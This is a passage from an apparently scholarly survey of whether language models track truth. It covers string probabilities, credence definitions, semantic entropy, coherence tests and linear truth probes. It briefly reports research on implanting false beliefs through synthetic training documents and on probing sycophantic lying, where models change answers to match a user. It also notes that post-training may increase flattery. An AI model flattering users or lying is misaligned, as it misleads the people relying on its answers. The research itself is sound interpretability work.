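A model can be trained to speak as someone else while its truth signal stays mostly the same, which suggests that the signal doesn't only record the model's persona. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures such as Darwin, and it took on the right identity 98% of the time. They then probed the model on false claims that the figure would have believed, such as that a luminous ether carries light. On a scale where the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one is at 1, role-play training moved these claims up by only 0.05. Some changes of character do affect the signal, however. Training on narrow harmful examples that make a model misbehave broadly moved denials and endorsements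 of historical atrocities up by 0.28.

### When most texts are wrong

In the artificial language, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that appears with it most often. The network has no other information about Australia. If the table that generated the texts had listed Sydney as the capital, the network would have stored "Sydney" and gone through the same steps. "Australia Sydney" would cancel, "Australia Canberra" would leave four entries, and a probe would classify the true statement as false.

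Falsehoods in the artificial language are also random, whereas real mistakes often follow a pattern. Suppose the false texts always give a country's largest city, such as Sydney for Australia, Istanbul for Turkey or São Paulo for Brazil. For a model that has memorised both lists, knowing which one a text uses still reduces the loss by H₂(ρ). But the hidden bit now only distinguishes capitals from largest cities, and swapping the labels "true" and "false" would not change the loss.

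Krestnikov's experiments with small models fit this analysis. In half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, he replaced names according to one consistent scheme, so that every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models showed no preference for the original versions. In his mathematical texts, the models preferred false solutions once a consistent false rule was more common than the correct one. They preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it supplied 80%.

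Co-occurrence can nevertheless lead a model to favour a true answer that only a minority of documents give. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 documents name Sydney as Australia's capital and 40 name Canberra. Suppose the Canberra documents are right about any other capital 95% of the time, and the Sydney documents only 60% of the time. About 34 of the Canberra documents and 13 of the Sydney documents would then name three other capitals correctly. After a document has done so, a well-trained model raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.40 to 0.73, because documents that are right about other capitals tend to name Canberra.

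A model may also *learn* more from sources that have proved reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), a model saw definitions of made-up names, each marked with one of two random strings. Only definitions with the first string agreed with other texts in the training data. When the model later trained on new definitions, it learned more from those with the first string, although nothing else in the new data indicated which to trust. A claim's influence can therefore depend on its source as well as how often it appears.

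Both effects depend on reliable sources being right about the question. A corpus of text written up to 1950 would contain many geology textbooks that were accurate about minerals and volcanoes but wrong about whether continents move. Their accuracy on other subjects would make a model more confident in the error. "Reliable" here means useful for predicting other text. When well-informed writers share a mistake, nothing in the text distinguishes it from what they know.

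Researchers can also test whether the signal follows the training text by changing what that text says. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as fact, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and on 40,000 ordinary web pages. Probes trained on general knowledge then mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, so the signal had followed the text even though the facts were unchanged. The method worked less well for claims that conflict with a lot of other knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. This suggests that the signal reflects both how often a claim appears and how well it fits with the rest of what the model has learned from text.

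For most statements, truth and agreement with the corpus coincide, so a probe that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan" cannot show whether a model tracks truth or agreement with the corpus. Surprising truths and popular misconceptions make a better test. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models correctly labeled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked about claims such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which is true but sounds false. They repeated the test at many points during the pretraining of OLMo3, a family of models whose developers publish intermediate versions. Even late in training, the models switched back and forth between following what is true and what merely sounds true, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

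## String probability and confidence in a proposition

A language model assigns every sentence a probability, which is the chance that a text consists of exactly those tokens. Researchers can obtain this probability without looking at the model's activations, but it can be high or low for reasons unrelated to truth. If they want the model's credence, or degree of confidence, in a proposition, they have to get it in some other way.

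### Probable strings and probable truths

By the chain rule, each further token multiplies the string probability by a number that is almost always below 1. With the invented probabilities used earlier, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has a probability of about 1.1 in 100 million, and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a probability of 7.2 in 100 million. Suppose the true sentence continues with ", which lies inland between Sydney and Melbourne". If each of the seven extra words has a probability of 0.3 (ignoring the comma), the probability of the true sentence falls to about 1.6 in 100 billion. The false sentence is then nearly 700 times as probable as the extended true one.

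Some fall in probability is reasonable, because the longer sentence makes more claims, any of which could be false. But someone who knows the geography would be only slightly less confident in the longer sentence, whereas its string probability is over 4,000 times smaller. A long string can be improbable even when each word is predictable. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street give the example of fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each, which together have a probability of 0.000014.

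The probability of an answer is also divided among its paraphrases. Suppose a user asks for Australia's capital, and the model gives 0.15 to each of "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" and "Canberra, of course", and 0.4 to "Sydney". The most probable response is "Sydney", which is false, although the model would name Canberra 60% of the time.

True completions compete for probability even when they differ in meaning. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) looked at how a very small model continues sentences about what a computer is and is not. The model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 as something a computer is not and 0.00003 as something a computer is. The true completion was about 170 times as probable as the false one, but its probability was still very low because it shared the total with the many other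 things a computer is not.

The string probabilities of a sentence and its negation do not sum to 1. Suppose the model gives "not" a probability of 0.01 after "The capital of Australia is", and then gives "Canberra" 0.05. The negated sentence has a string probability of 4.5 in 100 billion. Adding this to the string probability of the original sentence gives about 7 in 100 million.

Dividing each probability by the sum of the two doesn't reliably measure confidence in a proposition. It gives the Canberra sentence 0.999, but if "Sydney" has a probability of 0.4 after "not", it also gives the Sydney sentence 0.97, and the two cities can't both be the capital. Both figures are high because people seldom write either denial.

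### From "yes" to a credence

Thomas Hofweber and colleagues propose a way around these problems in *Are language models rational?*. They put the proposition into a question and look only at the probabilities of the model's replies. The simplest version is

cr(p) = P("Yes" | "Is it the case that p?"),

where cr(p) is the credence in p. They reject it because a model can also agree by replying "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more", so this figure is too low. Their second attempt adds up all such replies:

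as(p) = Σ P(s | "Is it the case that p?"),

where s runs over every reply that assents to p. This is still too low, since some of the probability goes to replies that avoid the question, such as a statement that an AI model cannot discuss the matter. They therefore define ds(p) in the same way for replies that dissent, and compare assent with dissent alone:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose a model is asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. It gives "Yes" a probability of 0.45, other forms of assent 0.15, all forms of dissent 0.2 and other replies 0.2. The first attempt counts only "Yes" and gives a credence of 0.45. The second counts all forms of assent and gives 0.6. The final definition divides the probability of assent by the total probability of assent and dissent, which gives 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

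The length of the proposition no longer lowers the result directly, because its words are now part of the context and the model doesn't have to predict them. Different ways of saying "yes" no longer compete either. The shares of assent and dissent for one question sum to 1 automatically, but the credence in the negation comes from a second question, "Is it the case that Canberra is not the capital of Australia?" If the model's share of assent is 0.75 for the original question and 0.4 for this one, its two credences sum to 1.15. Hofweber and colleagues allow this deliberately, because they regard summing to 1 as a requirement of rationality, and a definition of credence should leave room for believers who fail to meet it.

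In practice, nobody can list every way of agreeing, so one suggested approximation is to count only "yes" and "no". The accuracy of this approximation has to be tested for each model.

The division also hides how rarely the model answered. A model trained to decline medical questions might assent to a claim about a drug with probability 0.003, dissent with probability 0.001, and decline otherwise. Its credence would again be 0.75, based on 0.4% of its replies.

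### Lies, rewordings and hedges

If a model had learned to deny that Canberra is the capital of Australia, Hofweber and colleagues' definition would give it a credence near 0 in that proposition, whatever its activations encoded. They accept that the definition fails for models that can lie. It measures what they call revealed belief, which shows up in answers to questions. Detecting a lie would require an account of the model's beliefs that doesn't depend on the text it produces, and they are unsure whether there can be one.

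Even for a model that never lies, the effect of wording makes it hard to define confidence in a proposition by string probability. Keeling and Street point out that models give different probabilities to answers after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although the questions mean the same. A definition that uses one wording needs a reason for that choice. Keeling and Street think that averaging over many wordings would also need a reason to expect the average to match a credence.

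Human judgements also depend on wording. Psychologists have found that people often judge an event more probable when its description lists the ways it could happen. A model whose answers change with wording may therefore still have credences, but a probability taken from one question is at best an estimate of them.

Hedged answers are harder to deal with. Keeling and Street consider essentially the same ratio of assent to assent plus dissent, and object that it leaves out "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely". A reply like "triangle" is ignored because it expresses no attitude to the proposition, but "probably" does express one. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "probably" 0.12, there is also no obvious rule for combining how likely each reply is with how much confidence it expresses.

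Hofweber and colleagues had already given a reason for leaving hedges out when determining a model's credences. A speaker should say "I am certain" only if her credence is very high, so we would want to check a model's hedges against its credences. That check would be partly circular if the hedges had helped determine the credences. Hofweber and colleagues suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", where only "p" counts as assent.

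This answers the objection that the exclusion is arbitrary, but it can give strange results. Suppose a model outputs "Probably not" with probability 0.9, "Yes" with 0.05 and "No" with 0.01. The definition gives the model a credence of 0.05/0.06, or about 0.83, in the proposition, even though its output is nearly always "Probably not". The definition works best for models that mostly output "Yes" or "No".

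### Grouping answers by meaning

This definition adds up the probabilities of replies that mean the same thing, an idea that Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 in a measure called semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used the measure to find questions that a model answers arbitrarily, with a different claim each time.

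Their program asks the model the same question ten times. A second language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to a question about France's capital, though the bare word "Paris" implies nothing by itself. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculates

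SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where c runs over the groups. If the answers' probabilities are unavailable, it uses each group's share of the ten answers instead.

Suppose the ten answers about Australia all have different wordings, but seven mean Canberra and three mean Sydney. Each string has a share of 0.1, so the entropy over strings is ln 10, or 2.303 nats. The entropy over meanings, called semantic entropy, is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.611 nats. If all ten answers had meant Canberra, the entropy over strings would still have been 2.303 nats, but the semantic entropy would have been 0.

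Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The grouping can separate answers that belong together. In one case, it separated "1 October 1998" from "1998", so the model seemed uncertain about a date it had got right. Because long answers have low probabilities, the standard version corrects for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. This works reasonably well but, as Farquhar and colleagues admit, has little theoretical justification.

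Semantic entropy isn't a credence, because it doesn't show which answer is more common. Seven answers for Sydney and three for Canberra would also give 0.611. The share of answers naming Canberra, 0.7, looks more like a credence in the proposition, but it depends on how the program samples. For one-word answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would change 0.7 to 0.84. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 with no cut-off for unlikely tokens is the natural choice, because it leaves the distribution learned in training unchanged.

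Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model makes consistently. If all ten answers mean Sydney, the entropy is 0. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports that, depending on the dataset, every sampled answer had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions that models got wrong. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven datasets. A score based on token probabilities across the same samples did better on all seven, with an AUROC of between 0.56 and 0.81.

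Several successors try to repair or extend the measure:

- *Semantic Energy* (2025) uses the model's raw scores for tokens, before their conversion to probabilities, to find uncertainty that remains when all the answers agree.
- *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) represents each answer as a list of numbers and groups answers whose lists are close together. It performs about as well without checking which answers imply each other.
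- *CoE* (2026) compares several models, each of which may be consistent while disagreeing with the others.
- Self-Assessment, a 2026 method described in the survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), turns the groups into options in a multiple-choice question and reads the probability that the model gives to each option.

The last of these comes closest to Hofweber and colleagues' approach, since it asks the model about the meanings it has produced.

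Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that better grouping won't solve the underlying problem, because these methods measure whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Different methods also give different results about which questions are most uncertain. Chen and colleagues took a set of science questions and compared the tenth rated most uncertain by semantic entropy with the tenth rated most uncertain by a method that asks the model whether its answer is true. Of the questions in either group, only 8% were in both.

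### Do the numbers obey probability theory?

Credences should be consistent with one another. The credences in a claim and its negation should sum to 1, and a specific claim should never get a higher credence than a more general claim that it implies. Researchers can test for this consistency without knowing which claims are true.

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, compiled 517 claims whose truth is unsettled, for example that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. GPT-4o wrote each claim, its negation, a more specific version and a more general version, and Freedman and Toni checked them by hand. They then asked seven models from 2023 and 2024 how likely each statement was, and averaged five replies.

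Averaged over the models, the probabilities of a claim and its negation added up to below 90% or above 110% in 72% of pairs. The figure was 53% for GPT-4o mini, the best model, and 94% for Llama 3, the worst. Asking the models to reason step by step made almost no difference. Models gave the more specific claim a lower probability in only 58% of pairs, and the more general claim a higher one in 72%. These last two figures somewhat understate the models' consistency, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures. Probability theory allows ties, and a model that answers in round numbers will produce many of them.

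More recent results depend heavily on how the researcher measures the model's confidence. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 short texts, each of which fitted exactly one of three labels. For each text and label, they asked the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B whether the label was right and whether it was not, giving 480 pairs of questions. They divided the model's probability for "yes" by its total for "yes" and "no", much as in Hofweber and colleagues' approximation. The two results in each pair should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.293 on average. In 196 pairs, the model gave "no" a higher probability than "yes" on both questions.

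When Li and colleagues asked the same model to write its probabilities down, the average error fell to 0.122, and the totals tended to be too high instead of too low. Jev, a commercial model that its developer trained to return probabilities instead of text, had an error of 0.064. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the method of measurement. Their test covered one language model with its reasoning mode turned off, and they cite another study in which GPT-5 gave claims and their negations almost perfectly consistent probabilities.

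Incoherent credences are a defect for anything that aims at truth. For one label, Qwen3.8-27B gave an average of 0.11 to the statement that the label applied and 0.42 to the statement that it did not. One way to score such a pair is to add the squared distances of the two numbers from the truth, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. The total is 0.97 if the label applies and 0.35 if it doesn't. Changing the credences to 0.345 and 0.655, which sum to 1, lowers the total to 0.86 or 0.24, so the coherent pair is more accurate in either case. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that incoherent credences can always be improved in this way. Hofweber and colleagues use his result to argue that a model trained to be truthful ought to be coherent, while a model trained only to predict contradictory text need not be.

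Incoherence can also be measured by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treated models' forecasts of share prices as prices for bets and calculated this profit. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other. The last should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. A trader who buys a third of a bet on each of the first two and sells a third of a bet on the last makes about 0.011 whatever happens.

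Across fifteen models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the user added that their phone battery was at 70%. Chance variation explains little of this, since 95% of the model's answers were the same in all five repetitions.

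When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all fourteen events in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. This result doesn't show whether the model already had a coherent view of the market that separate questions failed to bring out, or just made its numbers add up once it had all the questions together.

Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. A person can be coherent while being certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow. Dragonevskiy found that larger models looked more coherent partly because they gave more extreme probabilities. When he adjusted one model's probabilities to make them coherent, reconciling claims with their negations raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, but forcing paraphrases to agree lowered it from 50% to 47%.

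### Whether the numbers are credences

Keeling and Street hold that a credence is a mental state that helps to explain what its owner does. They think that models may have credences, but doubt that any current method measures them. When a model states a percentage, sampling could have produced a different one. The share of sampled answers may carry information about a credence, but nobody has explained why the two should match. Token probabilities apply to replies, and because of the problems with hedges and rewording, there is no clear rule for using them to assign probabilities to propositions.

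One response is to use the numbers without calling them credences. If claims given a probability of 80% are true 80% of the time, the numbers are useful whether or not the model has credences. Keeling and Street reply that many researchers also hope to train models to report their own confidence honestly. A model could give well-calibrated figures just by imitating a well-calibrated person.

Hofweber and colleagues' definition gives a more direct answer, at least for models that have beliefs. It derives the credence from the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't depend on random sampling or on what the model reports about itself. The definition is also compatible with the finding that Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities err in the opposite direction from its yes-or-no answers. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish between having a credence of 0.99 in a proposition and believing that its probability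 is 0.99, and a written percentage might express only the second.

But a definition can't establish that the ratio of assent to dissent functions as a credence. On their own account, a stronger belief is harder to give up when new evidence appears. If the ratio measures strength of belief, a model should abandon a claim at 0.95 less readily than one at 0.75, however the question is worded. Coherence tests don't check this, because they compare a model's answers only with one another.

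## Truth directions in internal states

Probes can sort simple statements into true and false ones, regardless of what the model would have answered. It is much less clear which property the probes measure.

### Training a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow the usual procedure:

1. Take statements that people have labelled true or false, in equal numbers. One of their sets has 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France."
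2. Run each statement through the model and record the activation at the final token in one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Compute the average activation over the training statements and subtract it from each activation.
4. Choose 4,096 weights, one for each number, so that the formula below gives a probability near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones.
5. Test the formula on statements that played no part in step 4.

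The formula is

p = σ(w · h),

where h is the activation after step 3, w is the list of weights, and w · h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. As before, σ turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in activation space, and p depends only on how far the activation lies along it. This is the truth direction. The language model's own weights stay the same throughout.

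Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, find a truth direction without fitting. They subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, as in the earlier steering experiment on Llama 3 8B. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (2, 1) for true statements and (0, 1) for false ones. The direction is then (2, 0). For a new statement at (1.8, 5), subtracting the overall average, (1, 1), gives (0.8, 4). Its score is 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 4 = 1.6, which gives a probability of 0.83 that the statement is true. The second number, which might encode the topic, has no effect on the score.

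More flexible probes don't seem to help. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe. The two most accurate were linear, and a small neural network did worse.

### Why the final token

The activation at a position depends on all the text up to that point, so the activation at a full stop can differ after "Canberra" and after "Sydney" even though the token is the same. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra.", the activation at the full stop can reflect the country, the city and the relation between them, which makes it a reasonable place to look for the truth of the sentence. The activation at "Australia" cannot reflect which city comes next, because information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones.

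Marks and Tegmark tested whether LLaMA-2-13B uses this information. They gave it two statements with the labels TRUE and FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and saved the activations. Finally, they ran the Chicago prompt again, replacing one activation at a time with its counterpart from the Toronto prompt, and measured how far the model's prediction moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

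Replacements had a large effect at three places: the city's name, the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, and the end of the prompt, where the model was already predicting its answer. The last word and full stop are the same in both prompts, so the activations there must carry information the model has computed from the statement. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is whether the statement is true.

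Ending each sentence with a full stop also makes the test cleaner. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Without the full stop, the final token is the word that differs, and a probe can exploit that difference directly. The average AUROC across six models was then 0.534 before the first layer. With the full stop, it was exactly 0.5 at that stage, so any later separation must come from the model's processing.

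Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions, seems to contribute most to separating true statements from false ones. In all fourteen models that Vicidomini tested, at the layer where truth was easiest to read, attention's contribution separated the two better than the rest of the layer did.

### Searching without labels

A probe trained on human labels can only be as good as the labels. In 2022, researchers tried to avoid this limit by using a logical property of truth: a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". They subtracted the average activation of each group, to remove the difference between the two words themselves. Then they looked for a probe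 with a small average value of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" texts. The first term requires the two to sum to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always giving 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 cost 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 cost 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, this method answered 71.2% correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy did not fall. The wrong answers did not affect most of the other models, so the evidence that the method resists this kind of misleading context comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

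Negation consistency is too weak to single out truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that *any* way of dividing questions into two groups can satisfy it perfectly. For example, questions can be divided by whether they have an odd or even number of letters. A probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to the odd questions, and the reverse to the even ones, has a loss of 0, so the loss does not favor truth over this division.

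The proof shows only that such a probe can exist. A linear probe might be unable to express most arbitrary divisions, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, whether film reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and stated her opinion, again chosen at random, and the probes learned to predict that opinion.

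The search found whatever distinction was most prominent in the activations. In the original experiments, this distinction often matched the correct answer, but the method did not guarantee that it would.

### The word "not"

Training a probe with labels keeps it from learning to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed" instead of true from false, but it can still learn something that only coincides with truth in its training data. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed this for an early set of probes, which failed on statements containing "not". A probe might classify both "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is not Canberra" as true.

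Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the failure in 2024 by describing truth with two directions instead of one. Let t_A be the average activation for true affirmative statements minus the average for false ones, and let t_N be the same difference for negated statements. One can always write

t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P.

The general direction, t_G, points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds something like t_A. How well it works on negated statements depends on

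t_A · t_N = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_G has length 2 and t_P has length 1, the result is 3, and true negated statements score higher than false ones. If the lengths are swapped, the result is −3, and the probe scores the false ones higher.

Vicidomini found such a reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a perfect score for the general direction on both affirmative and negated statements in the larger Qwen3-32B.

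Marks and Tegmark suggest that the polarity direction may represent whether a sentence links closely associated things, such as Beijing and China. Affirmative sentences that link such things are usually true, but "Beijing is not in China" contains the same association and is false.

Poulis and colleagues show that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, its AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, whereas a missing signal would give 0.5. The probe ranked nearly every false negated sentence above every true one, as it would if it measured association.

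In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. In later layers, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition in the model's processing. An association seems to appear in earlier layers and the effect of "not" in later ones, so two researchers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one looked only at layer 7 and the other only at layer 20.

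### How much the wording gives away

A probe can also score well because the wording of the statements predicts their truth labels. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this by training classifiers only on short sequences of letters and words from Marks and Tegmark's statements. These classifiers used no language model and had no knowledge of the world.

They did little better than chance on most of the sets, but they correctly classified 99% of sentences like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and 97% of those with "smaller". This is because a sentence that begins "Ninety-six is larger than" is nearly always true. A high probe score on these sentences is therefore not evidence that a model represents truth.

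Transfer between subjects is much better evidence, because clues in the wording rarely carry over. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on both sets of number comparisons and tested them on statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". The probes were right 97% of the time in the two larger LLaMA-2 models, while Garg's wording classifier was right 49% of the time. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations scored 96% and 99% on negated translations. The wording classifier scored 50%, so the probes had found something that was not in the surface of the text.

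Other transfers look worse under the same check. The wording classifier trained on "larger than" got every "smaller than" sentence wrong, because an opening number that suggests a true "larger than" sentence suggests a false "smaller than" one. Marks and Tegmark's probe for the 13B model got 93% of these sentences wrong, so it had learned little more than the wording. Their probe for the 70B model got 55% right.

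### Statements that take work, and facts the model lacks

The sentences so far require a model to recall one or two facts. Poulis and colleagues also used sentences that require counting, such as the true sentence "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on such sentences had an AUROC of 0.82 on new ones. A probe trained on the same task with only two cities scored 0.57, not far above chance. With two cities, the model can compare two facts and doesn't need to keep count.

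Arithmetic gave a similar result. For equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", the signal was clear but appeared in later layers than for facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on these equations transferred to the factual sentences with an average AUROC of 0.96. But probes trained on equations with two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three. These low scores may not be due to the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models, which had between 2 and 9 billion weights, could do the arithmetic, and a probe cannot find a result that the model never computed. The model may also store the result in a form that no linear probe can read.

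The best truth direction also depends on the instructions in the prompt. For simple facts, asking whether the statement was correct gave a best direction almost at right angles to the one for the statement alone. Probes trained on one kind of prompt sometimes failed on the other.

Vicidomini asks how many directions a model needs for facts that it knows less well. He compares two readings of the same activations: the position along a single direction, and a full probe that can combine as many directions as it likes. If truth lay entirely along one direction, the two would do equally well. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the following results:

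| Statements | Single direction | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs of more obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs mixing obscure facts with popular misconceptions | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model could complete only 32% of a sample of the obscure facts. Vicidomini concludes that truth spreads over more directions when a model knows less, and that within a family of models the gap shrinks as knowledge grows.

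His figures only partly support this. Both readings get much worse on obscure facts, but the gap between them grows by just 0.011, on a small set of pairs. The gap does fall from 0.141 to 0.118 between the two Llama models as the share of known facts rises from 36% to 42%. But it rises slightly between the two Granite models, from 0.144 to 0.150, although the larger one has a higher share of known facts. The smallest Qwen model has a lower share than the next one up but a smaller gap. Post-training cut the gap in Gemma-2-2B from 0.098 to 0.007 while the share of known facts fell by two percentage points. The jump to 0.203 is the clearest result in the table, and Vicidomini attributes it to the variety of statements that one direction has to cover.

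### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, test variety directly. They trained probes on five kinds of statement in Llama-3.3-70B:

- definitions, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- facts about the world, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical inferences;
- facts within a fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor";
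- descriptions of conduct that people would generally call ethical or unethical.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and transferred well to the other four.

They then tried two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science question and noted its answer. They asked again with a biography of the user, who claimed expertise and proposed an answer. They counted the model's second answer as a lie if it had changed to match the user's, and as honest if it had stayed the same. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying.

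The other test reversed what the user wanted, with the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A false statement now did what the user asked, so Ying and colleagues labelled the true statements as lies. A probe that measured only truth should rank these cases backwards and score near 0, while one that measured only whether the model did what the user asked should score near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, which matches neither prediction.

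A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every kind of statement and both kinds of lie, about as well as the separate probes did on their own domains. Ying and colleagues infer that both general and domain-specific directions exist. To separate them, they trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until they had removed the general directions and those shared by several domains. Probes trained on what was left each worked within one domain and were close to chance on the others.

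A general direction may therefore exist even when transfer fails. But it can't just measure whether a statement is true, because in the reversed test it has to classify false statements as honest and true ones as lies. It might measure something closer to honesty, or to giving the response the situation calls for. Ying and colleagues also consider the possibility that it is a blend of several specific directions and doesn't measure any single property.

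Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report more separation. They found directions for correct answers to school science questions, biology questions, and questions that invite popular misconceptions. In two of three small models, these directions were nearly at right angles, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.15. (A cosine is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle.)

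Two probes at right angles can still classify every statement alike, however, if they differ only in dimensions where the activations don't vary. Activations have thousands of dimensions but vary mostly along a few, under a hundred in Ying and colleagues' data. When Ying and colleagues weighted each dimension by how much the test activations varied, the angle between two probes explained 98% of the variation in their transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. Still, Armstrong and colleagues' direction for science questions did fail on the misconceptions, so in that case the separation was more than an artefact of the measure.

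Post-training changes these relationships. In the pretrained versions of two Llama models, probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethics detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74. After post-training, this fell to 0.62 in the 70B model and 0.59 in the 8B model. Ying and colleagues suggest that this drop may help explain why chatbots flatter their users more than pretrained models do. The drop and the increase in flattery occur together, but no experiment has shown that one causes the other.

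### Steering along the direction

A probe can detect information that doesn't affect a model's behavior. Steering along the probe's direction tests whether the model uses that information.

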